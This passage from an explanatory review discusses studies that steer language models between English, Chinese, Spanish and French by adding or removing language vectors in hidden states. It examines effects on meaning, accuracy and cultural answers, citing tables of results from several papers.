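| Gemma-4-12B | Chinese | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Chinese | 11.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish | 23.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spanish | 20.2 | 35.9 |

Steering towards English was easier in all eight cases, while neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish. Part of the gap for Chinese may come from the measure, which counts Chinese characters. Ordinary Chinese answers scored only 0.890, so the 0.8 threshold is hard to reach, whereas any text without Chinese characters counts as English. The gap is still clear for Spanish, which was measured with a language classifier.

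A likely explanation is that these models return to English when disturbed. Random vectors also moved some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. If so, steering towards English can succeed partly through disruption, while steering towards French or Spanish has to overcome this tendency. The tendency would fit the larger share of English in most training text, although the study did not vary that share.

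Removing the language axis had a similar effect. Srivastav set each hidden state's position on the axis to the average of the two languages and left the rest of the state unchanged. For Chinese prompts in Qwen 3.5-2B, removal in the early and middle layers left the answers almost entirely Chinese. The share of Chinese characters fell sharply, to 0.176, only with removal at the last layer. Srivastav concludes that the axis is one useful part of a broader representation. If it held all the information about language, removing it should have had a large effect at every layer. Removal at earlier layers may also matter less because later layers can recover the language from the rest of the text.

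Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, tested a similar operation on texts that change language halfway. They took 1,000 English passages from TED talks, translated the second half of each, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those for the all-English version. Adjusting a single language axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced this distance by 42 per cent for Chinese but only 8 per cent for Spanish. Hindi, which like Chinese uses a different script from English, did not improve at all, so script alone does not explain the difference. Goncharov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the adjustment preserved meaning and fluency.

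### Does the meaning survive?

Srivastav compared each steered answer with the model's unsteered answer. BERTScore, which uses another model's hidden states to estimate how similar two texts are, averaged 0.864. Srivastav warns that this score can stay high when facts change, so a language model also judged 800 pairs of answers without being told which one had been steered.

The clearest success was a group of 18 answers that Qwen 3.5-2B switched from Chinese to English. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 for preserved meaning. The judge found the facts preserved in 13 and a contradiction in two. The group is small and was selected because the language switch had worked without much repetition, so it shows what steering can achieve under good conditions. In the wider set, the meaning often changed along with the language.

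The published English–Spanish samples show that steering can change more than the language. In one prompt, a news sentence, a professor of medicine says that some research is still at an early stage. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B identifies the professor and the diabetes association. With steering at layer 19, it writes in Spanish that it hopes the information is useful and asks whether the question is about diabetes or nutrition. It also misspells the first word, "Espero", as "Esper". With steering at layer 18, it names the professor and his post in good Spanish. In the opposite direction, steering at layer 14 produces an answer that begins "La statement you provided", with a Spanish article before an English noun.

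Srivastav tested ability with 200 multiple-choice science questions in English, again on Qwen 3.5-2B:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese (per cent) | Valid answer format (per cent) | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5 | 99.0 | 85.5 |
| Moderate steering | 98.0 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| Strong steering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, so only the remaining 5 points of the loss under moderate steering may be due to the vector, and that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 174 steered answers in a valid format, 92.5 per cent were correct. The model could still solve the questions, but it more often failed to finish in the required format. A direction that changes only the language should not affect the model's ability to follow a format.

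### Subtracting what many languages share

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, tried to remove content from language vectors before steering with them. For each language l and each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the FLORES-200 translations. They then averaged these vectors over all the languages to get a content vector c, and subtracted it:

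r(l) = v(l) − c

When the prompt and the requested answer are in the same language, they add r for that language. To move from English to French, they add r(French) − r(English), scaled to a chosen length. But in this difference the content vector cancels:

[v(French) − c] − [v(English) − c] = v(French) − v(English)

The resulting direction is the ordinary average difference between the English and French versions of the same sentences, so it still includes differences in accents, elision, typical letter sequences, token counts, grammar and any habits of the translators.

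Using r(French) alone would give a different vector, because it removes whatever French has in common with the average language. Suppose ten languages differ in training-data share, with English at 0 on a rarity scale and the other nine at −6. The average is −5.4, so the rarity component is −0.6 in r(French) and +5.4 in r(English). Subtracting r(English) from r(French) gives −6, as before. A researcher who wanted the vector to reflect training share less could therefore add r(French) alone. Accents would largely remain in r(French), because many other languages do not use them as French does.

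Sterz and colleagues steered three models that had received explicit instructions about the answer language. With English prompts that asked for French, the share of lines in French rose from 94.0 to 99.7 per cent for Llama 3.1, from 93.4 to 95.1 for Qwen 2.5 and from 87.0 to 96.2 for Gemma 2. The models had far more difficulty when the prompts were in various other languages. For these, Sterz and colleagues also measured the percentage of questions that received a correct answer in French:

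| Model | Lines in French, unsteered | Lines in French, steered | Correct in French, unsteered | Correct in French, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.7 | 97.2 | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.5 | 94.5 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 32.6 | 78.6 | 18.9 | 32.1 |

Accuracy rose in all three models, but much less than the use of French. Dividing the number of correct answers by the share of French lines gives a rough accuracy for the French answers alone. This falls from 72 to 29 per cent for Llama 3.1, from 75 to 45 for Qwen 2.5 and from 58 to 41 for Gemma 2. The questions that the models answered in French without steering may have been easier, so the vector may not have caused the whole fall. Still, these results do not support the claim that switching to French leaves ability unchanged. A second version, which added a small trained component to the vector, reached 50.0 per cent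 correct for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so these two models could do better in French than they did with the vector alone.

The evidence that a model keeps its abilities is stronger when the vector only reinforces the language of the prompt. Adding the vector changed Llama 3.1's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on multiple-choice questions in German, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili and Chinese. But the model only had to give the chosen option, so these results are little evidence of how well it writes.

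In one French example, steering changed the content of the answer as well as its language. A German prompt asked Llama 3.1 to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French. Without steering, the model answered "Proxima Centauri" in German. With steering, it answered in French that the closest star is the Sun, which is correct, but the sentence was ungrammatical.

A French vector can also improve performance without changing the output language. Kirtane and Huang gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English followed by a maths question in French, and added their English–French vector to the hidden states of the prompt. Accuracy rose from 61.9 to 70.2 per cent. Spanish and Bengali vectors of the same length both gave 65.5 per cent, and random vectors averaged 64.3. The French vector therefore seems to have a specific effect, but the percentages suggest a test set of 84 questions,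 so its lead over the Spanish vector would be only four questions. Worked examples in French gave only 65.5 per cent. If the vector's advantage over them is not due to chance, it did something other than make the English examples resemble French ones.

### How many dimensions carry the switch?

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tests whether a small part of the hidden state is enough to change the language. It averages the final-layer hidden states of 50 English sentences and of their French translations, then picks the 400 dimensions (of 4,096 in Llama-2 7B) in which the two averages differ most. While the model runs, it overwrites only these dimensions, at one middle layer, with scaled values from the French average. A variant needs only French text and picks the dimensions that change most between a middle layer and the last one.

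The prompts contained a request to translate an English sentence but did not name the target language. Llama-2 7B wrote French in 99.1 per cent of cases when the 400 dimensions were overwritten. The variant reached 98.3 per cent, and an earlier method that switches individual neurons on and off reached 83.7 per cent.

Translation quality was somewhat lower, however. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, was 22.7 for the 400 dimensions and 28.2 for the neuron method. Each score covers only the outputs in French, so the methods were not compared on exactly the same sentences. Their BERTScores were almost equal, at 0.940 and 0.945, so the BLEU gap may reflect wording more than meaning. The study also found that strong interventions tend to make translations more literal and less fluent, which is a change of style.

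The effect also depends on how many dimensions are overwritten. With 50 dimensions, about 1 per cent of the hidden state, a combined score for language and translation quality averaged 13.62 over five languages, or 86 per cent of the 15.80 reached with 400. Overwriting more dimensions increased the use of the target language but lowered BLEU, so the extra ones probably carry some content as well. Overwriting makes this loss worse because it sets a dimension to the same value for every sentence, whereas adding a vector would at least preserve the differences between sentences.

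Even a small set of dimensions can contain more than language. In the variant that uses text in one language, French shares 152 of its 400 dimensions with Spanish and 143 with German, but also 105 with Chinese and 88 with Japanese. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39. Some of the dimensions French shares with Chinese may distinguish other languages from English. Others may change between the middle and last layers for any text, and running the same comparison on English text would identify these.

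### Do language vectors also move culture?

Parallel sentences have the same subject matter in every language, so a vector built from them should contain little about France. A model may still associate French with France, and adding the vector could bring that association into its answers.

In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to use this association. They entered a competition on everyday knowledge about different regions, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. For each language, they averaged the hidden states of 1,000 FLORES sentences and subtracted the average for the other languages. They added the resulting vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct while the model answered multiple-choice questions in English, using the French vector for questions about France.

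The system answered 86.96 per cent of the questions correctly and came seventh of 17, but a comparison with the same model unsteered better shows whether the vectors helped. The best gains for individual regions were about 1.5 points, scores for other regions fell, and the average change stayed below half a point. Random vectors of the same length had effects close to zero, while the language vectors' effects varied more and included some clear losses. The language vectors therefore affected some answers about culture, but not reliably in the intended direction.

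Al Ghussin and colleagues point out that their method conflates language with culture. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador all received the same Spanish vector, and a French vector would not separate France from Quebec. Some regions received the vector for a different language, such as Malay for Chinese speakers in Singapore. The prompt also named the region, so the model could identify the relevant culture largely without the vector.

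In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) removed the place names from a similar set of questions, so the language of the question was the only clue. They tested six languages, not including French, on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adding the average difference between English and the language of the question raised accuracy on general knowledge by 0.3 points but lowered it on questions about local culture.

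Even a direction that encodes only language could have this effect. If someone asks for "the emergency number" without naming a country, the language is good evidence of where they live, and a model that uses this evidence should change its answer when the language changes. The loss therefore does not show that the vector itself contained cultural information.

Questions that name a place would distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could ask a model in English for the emergency numbers in Lyon and Montreal, which are 112 and 911, and add the English–French direction. If the direction encodes only language, both answers should switch to French and the numbers should stay the same. If the answer for Montreal changed to 112, the direction would encode something about France as well as French.
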